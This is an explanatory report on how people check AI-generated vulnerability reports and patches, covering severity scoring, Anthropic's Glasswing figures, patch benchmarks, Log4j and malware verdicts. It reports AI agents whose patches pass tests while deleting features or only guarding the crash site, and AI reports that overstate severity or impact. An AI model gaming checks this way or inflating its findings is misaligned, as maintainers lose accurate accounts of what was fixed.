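Even a reachable bug is a vulnerability only if it lets attackers do something the project means to prevent. Suppose a command-line program writes a file wherever its user tells it to, and a researcher shows that one command overwrites an important file. The person typing the command could have deleted the file anyway, so the attack gains them nothing.

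Now suppose a website passes text from strangers to the same program, so those strangers can overwrite the file. The program's maintainers may say the website should have checked the text first, and the website's owners may say the program should have refused it. Both sides can agree on every fact about the code and still disagree about whether the program has a vulnerability.

Whether a real flaw matters is partly a decision about responsibility, and the people who run the project make it. If they write down their threat model, an outsider can apply it to the clear cases. Pogorelec reports that OSS Scanner lets maintainers specify which inputs to treat as malicious and how to rate severity, so the scanner starts with some of their knowledge. Anthropic acknowledges that its reports can still get a project's security assumptions wrong.

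Maintainers also change their minds. Stenberg's weekly letter of 18 April 2026 describes how he confirmed a vulnerability, then withdrew the verdict and called it just a bug. Something similar seems to have happened with the November batch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted six confirmed vulnerabilities when curl had published 34 of the 45 reports, but Stenberg's total for all 45 was five.

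Curl has tried to get more people involved in these judgments. Since 26 October, the project has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues (Cornelißen 2026, *Glasswing*). In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites outsiders to comment on the verdicts and help keep the project honest. A drawback of the public reports is that reporters have to estimate a flaw's severity before curl has assessed it, because publishing a serious flaw before it is fixed would expose it to attackers.

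### How severe it is

Many organisations rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns the answers to fixed questions into a score from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 has eight basic questions. Four are about the attack: whether it works over a network, whether it depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something. One is about whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The other three are about how badly the attack harms the secrecy, correctness and availability of data or services.

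The public database GCVE shows the answers for one curl flaw, CVE-2025-13034. The attack works over a network, needs no privileges and no action by a user, but depends on conditions that the attacker doesn't control. It can do serious harm to the correctness of data and none to its secrecy or availability. Each answer has a fixed weight. When the damage stays within the component, the calculation is

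impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.22

The sum is 5.82, which CVSS rounds up to 5.9, a medium score. The 0.44 is the weight for an attack that depends on outside conditions. If an assessor decided that the attack did not, the weight would be 0.77, exploitability would rise to 3.89 and the score would be 7.5, which is in the high range of 7.0 to 8.9. A disagreement over one answer can therefore move this flaw from medium to high.

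Assessors can disagree with each other and with their own earlier ratings. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and asked them to evaluate common types of vulnerability. The respondents answered some questions inconsistently, even for the types at the top of a standard list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. In a follow-up survey of 59 participants, 68% changed their severity ratings for vulnerabilities from the first survey. A single assessor's score is therefore weak evidence of how severe a flaw is.

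The curl project refuses to use CVSS. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls the system broken and rates flaws as low, medium, high or critical, without numbers. Other organisations score curl's flaws anyway. In *NVD damage continued*, Stenberg (2023) complained that the US National Vulnerability Database did so without asking the project for help. He argued that somebody who doesn't know the code would find it almost impossible to second-guess curl's ratings from its advisories. Stenberg (2024) recounts in *The CVE-2024-11053 Sunday shenanigans* that in December 2024 several security websites reported a "CRITICAL" flaw that curl had announced as low.

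Stenberg is right that the maintainers know more about the code than an outside assessor usually does. But they also have more reason to prefer a low rating, because it brings less bad publicity and less pressure to hurry.

AI models have so far tended to rate severity too high. Echo, a company that sells software supply-chain security, looked at 27 of Anthropic's published findings with entries in the CVE catalogue. Help Net Security reports the model's ratings and those of independent scorers and the projects' maintainers.

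| Severity | Rated by Claude Mythos Preview | Rated by independent scorers and maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The ratings differed for 14 of the 27 findings, and the model's rating was higher in 13 of them. In the other case, the model underrated a flaw in jq, a data-processing tool. A security team that started with the eight "critical" findings would have found that only one deserved the label.

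A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the published findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In an earlier post, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability data vendor VulnCheck, had objected that Anthropic publishes the ratings without the CVSS answers behind them. An outsider can see that Claude and a maintainer disagree but not whether they disagree about, say, the privileges an attacker needs.

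In the curl batch, by contrast, Claude rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity and one as medium, so it had not exaggerated their severity compared with other vulnerabilities. The maintainers mostly objected to calling them vulnerabilities at all.

### Severity in a network the tester can see

A penetration test is an authorised attack on an organisation's systems to find weaknesses. The tester works on an actual network, so questions about how a program is installed there have definite answers. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 40 participants. The researchers paired participants with similar experience and gave one member of each pair, chosen at random, an AI coding agent. Each participant then had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a test network and report what they found.

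Participants with the AI agent averaged 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for those without it. They also gave the reviewers nearly three times as many claimed findings to check, 411 in total compared with 139. The AI-assisted claims were only somewhat less reliable. The reviewers rejected 25.5% of them, and the paper's other figures imply that they rejected about 19% (27 of 139) of the claims by people working alone.

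Some of the AI-assisted reports overstated what the attack had achieved. One participant's model described a suspected password-reset flaw in JumpServer, a system for managing access to other machines, as an account takeover, although nobody had reset a password or logged in to an account. Another participant who came across the same flaw told the model to state that the attack was incomplete, and the final report did so. A third report described a real theft of credentials but named the wrong machine. Yu and colleagues give these as individual cases and don't report how often impact was overstated. The 25.5% also includes claims that the reviewers rejected for other reasons, such as repeating another finding.

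To catch errors of this kind, a reviewer has to compare each claim with the record of what happened. That took some work because the 20 participants with AI left 2,250 logs and other files, and the evidence for one finding was often spread over several of them.

Once the reviewers had removed the invalid claims, severity was fairly easy to agree on. Two experts independently rated the 128 distinct findings on a five-level scale and gave the same rating to 115 of them (90%). The scale is based on what the tester demonstrated. Complete control of a machine, for example, counts as critical. CVSS assessors instead judge what an attack could do, often from a written description. This difference probably explains much of why the two experts agreed more often than CVSS assessors do, although the test was small, with only two experts and one network.

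### Whether anybody already knew

A report is only useful to a maintainer if it describes a problem that the project hasn't already dealt with. Anyone can search the project's public bug list and recent changes. But other researchers may have reported the same flaw privately, and only the maintainers and the people they work with can see those reports. Even they can't see flaws that others have found but not yet reported.

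Duplicate findings are common now that many people search the same code. Before launching OSS Scanner, Anthropic had penetration testers examine 97 high- or critical-severity findings from an early version. Pogorelec reports that 11 were genuine but duplicated a known issue or another finding. Garrity found 18 published cases in which the maintainers had already fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. In one case, the security company AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

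It can also be hard to tell whether two reports describe the same bug. One mistake can cause crashes in several places, so a reviewer has to trace each crash back to its cause. A single finding can also contain more than one bug. One of Anthropic's findings in the FreeBSD operating system combined two memory errors and has two numbers in the CVE catalogue.

Anthropic sent many maintainers more than one report of the same bug. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by 8 October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for them. By 2 November the count had fallen to 3,225. Anthropic explains that it stopped counting many reports because they duplicated its other findings, along with some that it had withdrawn. Maintainers may have spent time on the duplicates before Anthropic corrected the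 totals.

### What "valid" means in Anthropic's figures

The 94.2% true-positive rate on Anthropic's dashboard comes from outside security firms. Their count of valid findings includes bugs that somebody had already reported and "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to repair, for instance because they fall outside the project's threat model or affect code that attackers can't normally reach (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic says it includes these because it learns what maintainers think only after they have received and assessed a report.

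A "valid" finding in this sense is close to what curl calls a real problem. The four batches below look similar by that standard but very different by stricter ones.

| Findings | Judged by | Number judged | Real problem | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Claude, May 2026 | Mostly outside firms | 1,752 | 1,587 (90.6%) | 1,094 (62.4%) confirmed as high or critical |
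| OSS Scanner trial, high or critical | Penetration testers | 97 | 96 (99.0%) | 85 (87.6%) met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure |
| Dashboard, all severities, November 2026 | Outside firms | 6,376 | 6,009 (94.2%) | No headline figure |
| OSS Scanner's reports to curl, November 2026 | curl's maintainers | 45 | 41 (91.1%) | 5 (11.1%) confirmed as vulnerabilities |

The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme of that name, which gives selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview. In those figures, 493 findings were real but less serious than the model had estimated, about three times as many as the 165 that were not real.

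The stricter tests differ, so the last column is not a ranking. Curl's 11% doesn't apply to Anthropic's other findings, because curl is one heavily examined project that had recently raised its standards. Claude had also rated nearly all of the curl findings as low severity, while the company's outside reviewers concentrate on findings of high and critical severity. For the same reason, the other three rows are weak evidence of how maintainers would judge the thousands of lower-rated findings that nobody has reviewed.

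The reviewed findings were not a random sample. Echo raised this objection in the summer, when outside firms had examined 1,900 of 23,019 candidates, and suggested that the high rate might apply only to the best ones. The same doubt applies to one of Anthropic's forecasts. In May the model had produced 6,202 findings that it rated as high or critical. Anthropic estimated that nearly 3,900 of them (62.4%) would be confirmed, assuming that the 4,450 findings still to be reviewed were as good as the 1,752 that reviewers had chosen first. A firm could test this assumption with fairly little work by reviewing a few hundred candidates picked at random.

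Maintainers are now doing more of the first checks. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects. It sent 3,225 of them (63%) without having its outside reviewers check them first, often because maintainers had asked for everything. Anthropic says OSS Scanner is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Curl chose to join, but Stenberg writes that it may reconsider if the findings remain so trivial.

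### 217 fixes or 629

In a November post highly critical of the programme, VulnCheck says that Anthropic had found 37,966 flaws in seven months but that maintainers had fixed only 217, only 15 of them since early September. Duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in the same two months. VulnCheck therefore doubts the rising true-positive rate. It adds that attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it attributes to Anthropic.

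Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's questions when he published his article, but its dashboard explains some of these points. The dashboard counts 629 reported flaws as "patched upstream", meaning that the maintainers have released a fix since receiving the report, whether or not they replied. The figure of 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list with an entry for each finding that the company has reported or plans to report.

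Anthropic doesn't say outright why the numbers differ. The most likely reason is that it marks an entry "fixed" only after revealing which flaw the entry refers to, and it usually keeps the details secret for some time after a patch. Garrity's September analysis fits this explanation, because he could see the project names for all 202 "fixed" entries, and the ledger doesn't show those names until the secrecy period ends.

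The argument that fixing has stalled depends heavily on which count is used. Between September and November, the ledger's count rose by 15, from 202 to 217, while the dashboard's rose by 208, from 421 to 629. So VulnCheck's claim that maintainers had fixed "just 15 more" is probably wrong. But outsiders can examine the published cases behind the 217, while they have to rely on Anthropic's word for most of the rest. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing them, and Anthropic said in May that it uses Claude to look for those fixes.

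Dividing either number by 37,966 is also misleading, since maintainers can't act on reports they haven't received. Of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported, maintainers had fixed 12% by the dashboard's count and 4% by the ledger's. Both percentages are low, although many of the reports were recent.

VulnCheck also appears to have misread the duplicates. In the ledger, "duplicate" means that a finding was the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, but VulnCheck took duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first while Anthropic's reports waited. If somebody else already knew about a flaw, Anthropic marks the entry as withdrawn, a label it also uses for other reasons. Duplicates don't reduce the true-positive rate because the firms count them as valid. VulnCheck is right, however, that a rate calculated this way can rise while maintainers receive more useless reports.

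The low number of known attacks is weaker evidence. The flaws may be hard to exploit, but it's also possible that maintainers fixed them in time or that nobody noticed the attacks.

The security writer Bruce Schneier had made a more basic complaint in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He found the small number of patches odd and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

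### What the ledger's hashes prove

To address the problem of trust, Anthropic publishes a hash for each finding in the ledger. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a document. Changing a single letter produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the text.

For each finding, Anthropic prepares a document with the project's name, the flaw's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings so far and a hash of the proof of concept. At first, Anthropic publishes only a hash of the document, which gives attackers nothing to use. When the secrecy period ends, it releases the document, and anyone can recalculate the hash in seconds and compare it with the published one.

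If the hashes match, Anthropic had this same document when it published the hash. It can't have rewritten a vague suspicion after seeing the maintainers' fix, or quietly lowered a severity rating that turned out to be too high. Anthropic also promises never to remove a hash, so people who keep copies of the ledger can check that withdrawn findings stay visible.

The date is less certain. Anthropic warns that the "date committed" comes from its own records and may be earlier than the day it calculated the hash, so an outsider can rely only on the date of a saved copy of the ledger. Even a reliable date shows only that Anthropic knew of the flaw by then, since somebody else may have found it earlier without telling anyone.

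A matching hash also doesn't show that the report is right. The report that got curl's flaw backwards would pass this check, and so would the five that the maintainers confirmed.

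## Checking that a patch is correct

Many flaw reports now include a suggested patch, a code change meant to remove the flaw. A maintainer has to check the patch, because a bad one can leave the flaw in place or, like the change proposed to curl, create a new one. Calling a patch correct involves four claims, and each needs a different check.

| Claim | Check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The reported input no longer triggers the flaw | Run the proof of concept before and after the patch | Minutes of machine time |
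| No other input triggers the same flaw | Generate related inputs and trace the flaw to its cause | Machine time and expert time |
| Nothing else broke | Run the project's tests and compare the program's behaviour with a reference version | Machine time, and judgment about what the program should do |
| The fix reached the versions people run | Look for it in every supported release | Maintainers' time, for as long as they support old versions |

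People can quickly check that a patch stops the reported attack input by running that input on the patched code. Passing tests rarely prove that no other input works or that the patch broke nothing else. Proving either claim requires ruling out every possible failure, and tests usually cover only some cases.

### Running the reported input again

The maintainer runs the proof of concept on the old program, sees the flaw, applies the patch, rebuilds the program and runs the same input again. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a third run, in which an AI agent removes the patch and confirms that the flaw comes back. This guards against the input having stopped working for an unrelated reason. All 23 patches in its small trial passed. However, the agent copied the test results itself, and the researchers did not rerun the tests. They also warn that passing does not show that a patch is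 correct in general.

Building the program takes most of the time needed to check a patch. Some flaws depend on timing and show up only in some runs, so Le, Shi and Xing (2026) run each proof of concept ten times in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*.

A patch can pass this check without repairing anything. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to fix a memory error in nDPI, a library that identifies types of network traffic. The agent deleted the whole block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections. The input no longer caused a crash, but the library lost a feature its users need.

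### Plausible patches before language models

Researchers ran into this problem well before AI agents wrote patches. GenProg, an early repair program, copied, deleted and swapped lines of C code until the result passed a project's tests. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for about $8 each.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They found that GenProg had produced a plausible patch, one that gives the right output on all the tests, for only 18 of the bugs. Some of the original test scripts had checked whether the program exited normally but not what it printed. The researchers read the plausible patches and judged that GenProg had correctly fixed two bugs. The 55 reported fixes cost $8 each, or $440 in total, which is $220 per correct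 fix.

Most of the patches amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a repair program that could only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

Their verdicts relied on researchers reading code, and other people might not have agreed with them. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2019), Xuan-Bach Le and colleagues had 35 professional developers judge 189 patches from eight repair tools, then compared the developers' verdicts with those of researchers and with the results of automatically generated tests. The researchers mostly agreed with the developers, but the generated tests missed most of the patches that the developers considered wrong. The paper therefore recommended using such tests to support human reading, not to replace it.

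### Whether other inputs trigger the same flaw

A crash often happens far from the mistake that caused it. Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. mruby's compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which another part of mruby runs. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in its code, the compiler sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked. The part that runs the instructions then treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and read outside its memory.

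The error detector showed where the bad read occurred. mruby's developers traced the problem back to the compiler and fixed it there. An AI agent instead added a check where the program crashed. The check prevented the crash for the reported input, which replaced part of a piece of text, but a similar operation on a list still caused a bad read because it used a different routine.

A maintainer can look for such inputs by fuzzing, as bug hunters do. Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of fuzzing on each flaw, for ten minutes each. Directed fuzzing starts from the proof of concept, follows the same route through the program and then branches off. Ordinary fuzzing is meant to reach as much of the program as possible. Directed fuzzing found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with 4 for ordinary fuzzing.

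The researchers used these inputs to test patches that 11 AI agents wrote for 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. They also checked whether each patched program still behaved normally. The table gives results for five of the agents.

| Agent | Stopped the reported input | Stopped all related crashing inputs | Kept normal behaviour | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
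| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

Across all 11 agents, an average of 83.1% of patches passed on the reported input, but only 45.3% passed every check. Rerunning the reported input also gave a misleading ranking of the agents. GPT-5 scored far higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash on that test but solved slightly fewer tasks.

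These flaws are harder to fix than average. Shen and colleagues chose cases in which the correct fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so an agent that patches the crash site will usually fail. The 45.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI patches work in general, but it shows how little people can learn from the reported input when the cause of a crash is elsewhere in the code.

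Twenty minutes of fuzzing also misses some incomplete fixes. The researchers read patches that had passed every check and found that about 7% of those from Codex and from Atlantis left part of the underlying mistake in place.

An attacker who studies a patch to find a way around it tests it harder than random variation does. *P2Patch* (2026) imitates this by having an AI system attack each patch after it has passed the usual checks. Across 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, the AI attacker got past the patch in 41% of runs. The system then has the patch revised to block the new attack as well. This made the final patches stronger, but the paper describes the method as bounded testing, not proof that a patch is complete.

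People write defective patches too. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites an earlier finding that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% leaving the flaw partly open and 5% introducing a new one. This rate isn't directly comparable with the AI results, because the flaws were different and no maintainer had reviewed the AI patches.

### Whether anything else broke

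Le and colleagues give an example in which two patches both remove a flaw but only one keeps the program working as intended. In the PHP language, the function range() lists the values between two endpoints. When one endpoint was a number and the other an empty list, PHP mistook them for text and crashed. PHP's developers corrected the test that decides whether the endpoints are text. Another possible patch adds a check just before the point where PHP crashed and reports an error unless both endpoints are text.

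Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP is designed to let programmers combine a number with text that contains a number, as in range(9.9, '0'), and the second patch rejects this. Any website that relied on the feature would stop working. The second patch fails a new test that the developers included with their fix to cover this case.

To find out how common this is, Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs whose official fixes had come with new tests. They hid those tests from the AI agents and ran them on the finished patches. With Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model they tried, 90.2% of patches stopped the reported input from triggering the bug and 94.6% passed the project's existing tests, but only 60.7% passed the developers' new ones. Of the 101 patches that stopped the reported input, 33 failed a new test.

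A patch can fail such a test and still fix the vulnerability. The rejected PHP patch closes the flaw, and somebody designing the language from scratch might prefer its stricter rule, but the tests check for the behavior PHP's developers wanted. A good patch can also fail for trivial reasons. In one run, an agent wrote a good patch but edited the same test file as the developers, so the scoring script could not add their test and recorded a failure. Le and colleagues now restore those files before scoring.

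**Differential testing** reduces the need to write down the right answer for every test. The tester runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for differences. If one version contains a trusted fix, a difference suggests that the patch in the other version changed something it should not have.

Meta's AutoPatchBench (2025), a set of 136 repair tasks, checks patches with fuzzing and differential testing in addition to the reported input. Its differential test compares values inside the running program with those in a correctly patched copy. Shen and colleagues object that two correct patches may reach the same result by different steps, so this comparison can reject a correct patch. Their own test compares only the final output. Only this test rejected 18 of the patches by Codex, and a manual review found that all 18 were wrong. Without it, the average share of tasks counted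 as solved would have been 8.1 percentage points higher.

A maintainer facing a new flaw has no trusted fix to compare a patch with, so *DeepDiff* (2026) uses the original, vulnerable program as the reference. This works well for behaviour unrelated to the flaw. But a correct patch has to change something, and somebody must decide whether each difference is part of the repair. In mruby, for example, the compiler bug could produce wrong results without a crash, so a correct patch would also change the output for some harmless-looking inputs.

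That decision can be hard even for ordinary bugs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses a re-test of 877 AI-written fixes that had passed the usual checks. Of these, 68 (8%) failed wider tests, and 260 (30%) behaved differently from the developers' fixes. People could not tell whether many of the differing patches were correct, even after examining them.

Large benchmarks therefore often check only that a patch is plausible. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) counts a patch as successful if it stops the crash and the project's tests still pass. By this measure, GPT-5.4 successfully patched 87.1% of the 920 vulnerabilities when given the crashing input. An expert had checked beforehand that each project's tests ran properly and covered the vulnerable code, and in the first round rejected 26% of the candidates that reached this check. The human effort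 goes into the oracle, as it does for flaw reports in Antiproof and Ulysses, but a project's tests are a much weaker oracle than a planted secret. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a small fraction of the successful patches only guard the site of the crash. They also defend judging patches by behaviour, because many good patches repair the code in a different place from the developers' fix and would be rejected if the text were compared.

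### A week of reading patches

Expert reviewers can catch errors that these tests miss. According to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), a reviewer reconstructs the cause of the flaw from the crash and judges whether the patch removes it. The paper describes this method as usually reliable but says it takes too much work to keep up with today's backlogs.

The best figures on the work involved come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven automated systems spent about 143 hours looking for flaws in open-source software and repairing them. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that a patch earned three to six points, and an input that crashed the software earned one or two, because a working patch saves developers more effort. The organisers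 tested each patch against the crashing inputs that all the teams had found, which made it harder to earn points with a patch that blocked only one input.

The scoring penalised wrong submissions lightly because the organisers wanted teams to experiment. A team lost about 6% of its score on a task if half its submissions were wrong, and 13% if 60% were. But a maintainer who receives one wrong patch for every right one loses far more than 6% of the benefit. Team Atlanta, which won with Atlantis, had a patch accuracy of 83.8%, while two other finalists had 31.7% and 23.3%, mostly because they submitted bursts of wrong patches for a few tasks.

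Zhang and colleagues later gave the competition's 63 planted flaws to Claude Code, running a model from early 2025. For 53 of the flaws, it produced a patch that passed every automatic check. Experts then read those patches and rejected 20 (38%). They rejected 26 of 57 (46%) from a simpler agent. One rejected patch, for a library that unpacks archives, was supposed to stop links in an archive from pointing outside the destination folder, but it also rewrote harmless relative links as fixed addresses.

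The review took one person-week for each agent. If that means 40 hours, it comes to about 45 minutes for each of Claude Code's 53 flaws, or 73 minutes for each of the 33 it fixed correctly. At the $72 an hour that Contrast Security assumed for an engineer, the week would cost $2,880, or 24 times the $120 in model fees.

Newer models make fewer such errors. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the test with ten combinations of agents and models from early 2026, and team members read all 630 patches. The best combination correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code a year earlier. About 20% of the best combination's patches that passed the automatic checks were still wrong.

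The reviewers found 145 such patches. The most common problem, in 55 cases, was that the patch changed or broke normal behaviour. In 38 cases the patch treated the symptom rather than the cause, and in 28 it added a check that was too weak. The reviewers could not agree on four patches. Having another AI model choose among patches from several agents usually gave better results than the best single agent. That may reduce the number of bad patches a maintainer has to read, but the model can only choose from what the agents produce, and its choice doesn't guarantee that a patch is correct.

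### The four Log4j releases of December 2021

Log4j is a widely used Java library that records what a program does. It had a feature called lookups, which replaced specially formatted text in a message with a value fetched from somewhere else, such as another server. It could contact the server through JNDI, a Java system for finding data and objects by name. Programs often log text that strangers send them, so a stranger could make Log4j fetch and run hostile code. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, received the maximum severity score of 10.

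The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees Log4j, released four versions in 17 days. Its public advisories describe what each one left open.

| Version | Released | Main change | Problem that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | 10 December | Turned off message lookups by default and limited JNDI to certain protocols and servers | Attackers could still reach JNDI under some non-default settings |
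| 2.16.0 | 13 December | Removed message lookups and turned JNDI off by default | Under some settings, text that referred to itself could crash the program |
| 2.17.0 | 17 December | Stopped the endless self-reference | Somebody able to change Log4j's settings could still use JNDI to run code |
| 2.17.1 | 27 December | Restricted that use of JNDI | |

Version 2.15.0 stopped the original attack in Log4j's default set-up, so a maintainer who reran the published input there would have seen the patch work. Apache took another three days to release a fix for the remaining route of attack. It also underestimated the remaining problem at first, describing it as a way to crash programs and scoring its severity at 3.7. Apache raised the score to 9.0 within days, after researchers showed that the flaw could expose data and run code.

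Strictly speaking, only version 2.16.0 repaired an incomplete fix for Log4Shell. The last two releases fixed related flaws that had been in Log4j for years and were discovered when many researchers examined it at once. Few patches get that much attention. With fewer people looking, 2.15.0 might have seemed correct for much longer.

Some AI agents still write fixes similar to the one in Log4j 2.15.0. Team Atlanta's test included a variant of Log4Shell, and many agents patched it by allowing JNDI lookups only through certain protocols. The reviewers rejected these patches because the correct fix was to disable JNDI lookups altogether. By then, the history of Log4j had been public for more than four years.

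### What a proof would settle

A machine-checked proof can cover every input, which fuzzing cannot do. Somebody writes a specification, an exact statement of what the code must do. A person or an AI system then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a program called a proof checker checks each step. The reader doesn't have to follow the proof or trust whoever wrote it, but still has to decide whether the specification describes the right behavior.

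For example, a repaired midpoint line in binary search computes low + (high − low) / 2, which avoids the oversized sum. A specification might require that, whenever 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the result lies between low and high and no step exceeds the largest number Java can store. A proof would establish this for all roughly 2^61 pairs of positions at once.

However, a patch that always returns low would meet the same specification. The search would still give correct answers, but it would check entries one by one from the start of the list. On the list of 1.5 billion entries, that might take 1.5 billion steps instead of 31, which an attacker could use to tie up a server. The proof would still be valid, so the reader would have to notice that the specification doesn't mention the middle.

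The PHP flaw presents the same difficulty. Both patches satisfy a rule that range() must never treat a non-text value as text. A specification that distinguished between the patches would have to state which mixtures of numbers and text PHP accepts, and only PHP's developers can decide that.

The reader must also check what the proof assumes about the rest of the program. A proof about the midpoint line doesn't cover a caller that passes in a negative position. In mruby, an agent could have proved that its new check always worked in the routine it had patched, while the compiler kept producing bad instructions for the other routines. For a small function with a short specification, reading these conditions may take much less time than reviewing the code. The harder the intended behaviour is to write down, the less time this saves.

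### Fixes that never reach a release

A correct patch protects users only once it reaches the version they run. Developers normally fix the main copy of their code first. *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022) describes how projects also keep separate copies of older versions, called stable branches, because many users stay on them. Copying a fix to an older version is called backporting. For Log4j, Apache had to publish separate releases for programs still running on Java 6 and Java 7.

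Some projects forget to backport security fixes to the releases they still support. In the interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, describes searching for security fixes that are in a project's main code but missing from its latest release. The developers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability, because their notes on the change often cited the security advisory. But backporting is largely manual, since only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Some projects have tools that copy marked fixes automatically, but people forget to mark them or the tools fail.

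The omission is dangerous because the main code is public. Attackers can read the fix, work out the flaw and use it against anyone running the latest release. By his own count, Nisimi's automated scans have found thousands of these gaps. But a missing fix doesn't always leave a release vulnerable. For example, the faulty code may have been added after the release.

A maintainer can use a proof of concept, if one exists, to check the patch on one release. They then have to repeat the check on every other supported version, and the proof of concept may need changes to work on older code. A backported patch also needs its own checks, since the code around it may differ.

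*Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026) could assemble the material for these checks for only 45 of 634 past backports (7%). Each of the 45 had a program that still built, a working proof-of-concept attack and a suitable test from the developers. The best automated tool, PortGPT, produced a patch that blocked the attack and passed the test in 36 of the 45 cases.

Users still have to install a fixed release once it is out. Orca Security reports that 46.2% of organisations remain exposed to Log4Shell, years after the fixes came out. Orca sells security scans, so it has an interest in such findings, but Log4j's maintainers have no better figure because they can't see which version each organisation runs.

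## Checking a verdict that a file is malicious

Malware is software written to harm or spy on the people whose computers run it. Its writers don't want anyone to examine it, whereas the maintainers of Log4j publish their code so that anyone can. An analyst who receives a suspicious file usually has only a binary, the machine code that the computer runs, without source code or documentation.

A verdict such as "this is NanoCore, a remote-access trojan" combines three judgments: that the program does certain things, that it is malicious, and that it belongs to a particular malware family. An analyst can often confirm what a program does by watching it run. Whether it is malicious depends on its purpose and who is using it, and the family name depends on what security companies have agreed to call it.

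### Two programs that control other computers

TeamViewer lets a technician see another person's screen and control their computer over the internet. NanoCore does much the same, but criminals use it to take over computers without the owners' knowledge.

An analyst can have a witness for the claim that either program controls a computer remotely. It could be a recording of the program receiving a command over the network and carrying it out, or the code responsible, which a second analyst can read. The witness might look much the same for both programs.

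To decide that only NanoCore is malicious, the analyst needs other information, such as who published the program and whether it hides from the computer's owner. Even a correct verdict on the file may not show whether someone is misusing the program. If a fraudster talks somebody into installing TeamViewer and then empties their bank account, the file is identical to the one a company's help desk uses. The analyst cannot tell from the file whether the owner knew what they were agreeing to.

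Security companies write rules for such cases, much as software projects write threat models. Help Net Security's *Project Ire* describes an AI system that applies Microsoft's public criteria, which have a separate category for potentially unwanted software. Programs that inject advertisements often fall into that category. Companies still disagree about how to classify such programs. *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018) found 997 download assistants and similar programs on which antivirus products gave inconsistent verdicts.

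A malware family is a group of malicious programs that share code or behaviour. An analyst can demonstrate the similarity, but the name is a convention. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues found files that behaved alike under names such as "backupmypc" and "mypcbackup", and many others with only a generic label. Professional analysts couldn't give a precise family name to about half of the malicious files in one batch. A correct name also doesn't identify the attacker, since different attackers can use the same malware.

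### Looking a file up, running it and reading it

Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021), in *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, interviewed 21 professional analysts at 18 companies. The analysts most commonly examined 5 to 20 files a week. Most began with a quick inspection or a test run, and some then read the code in depth.

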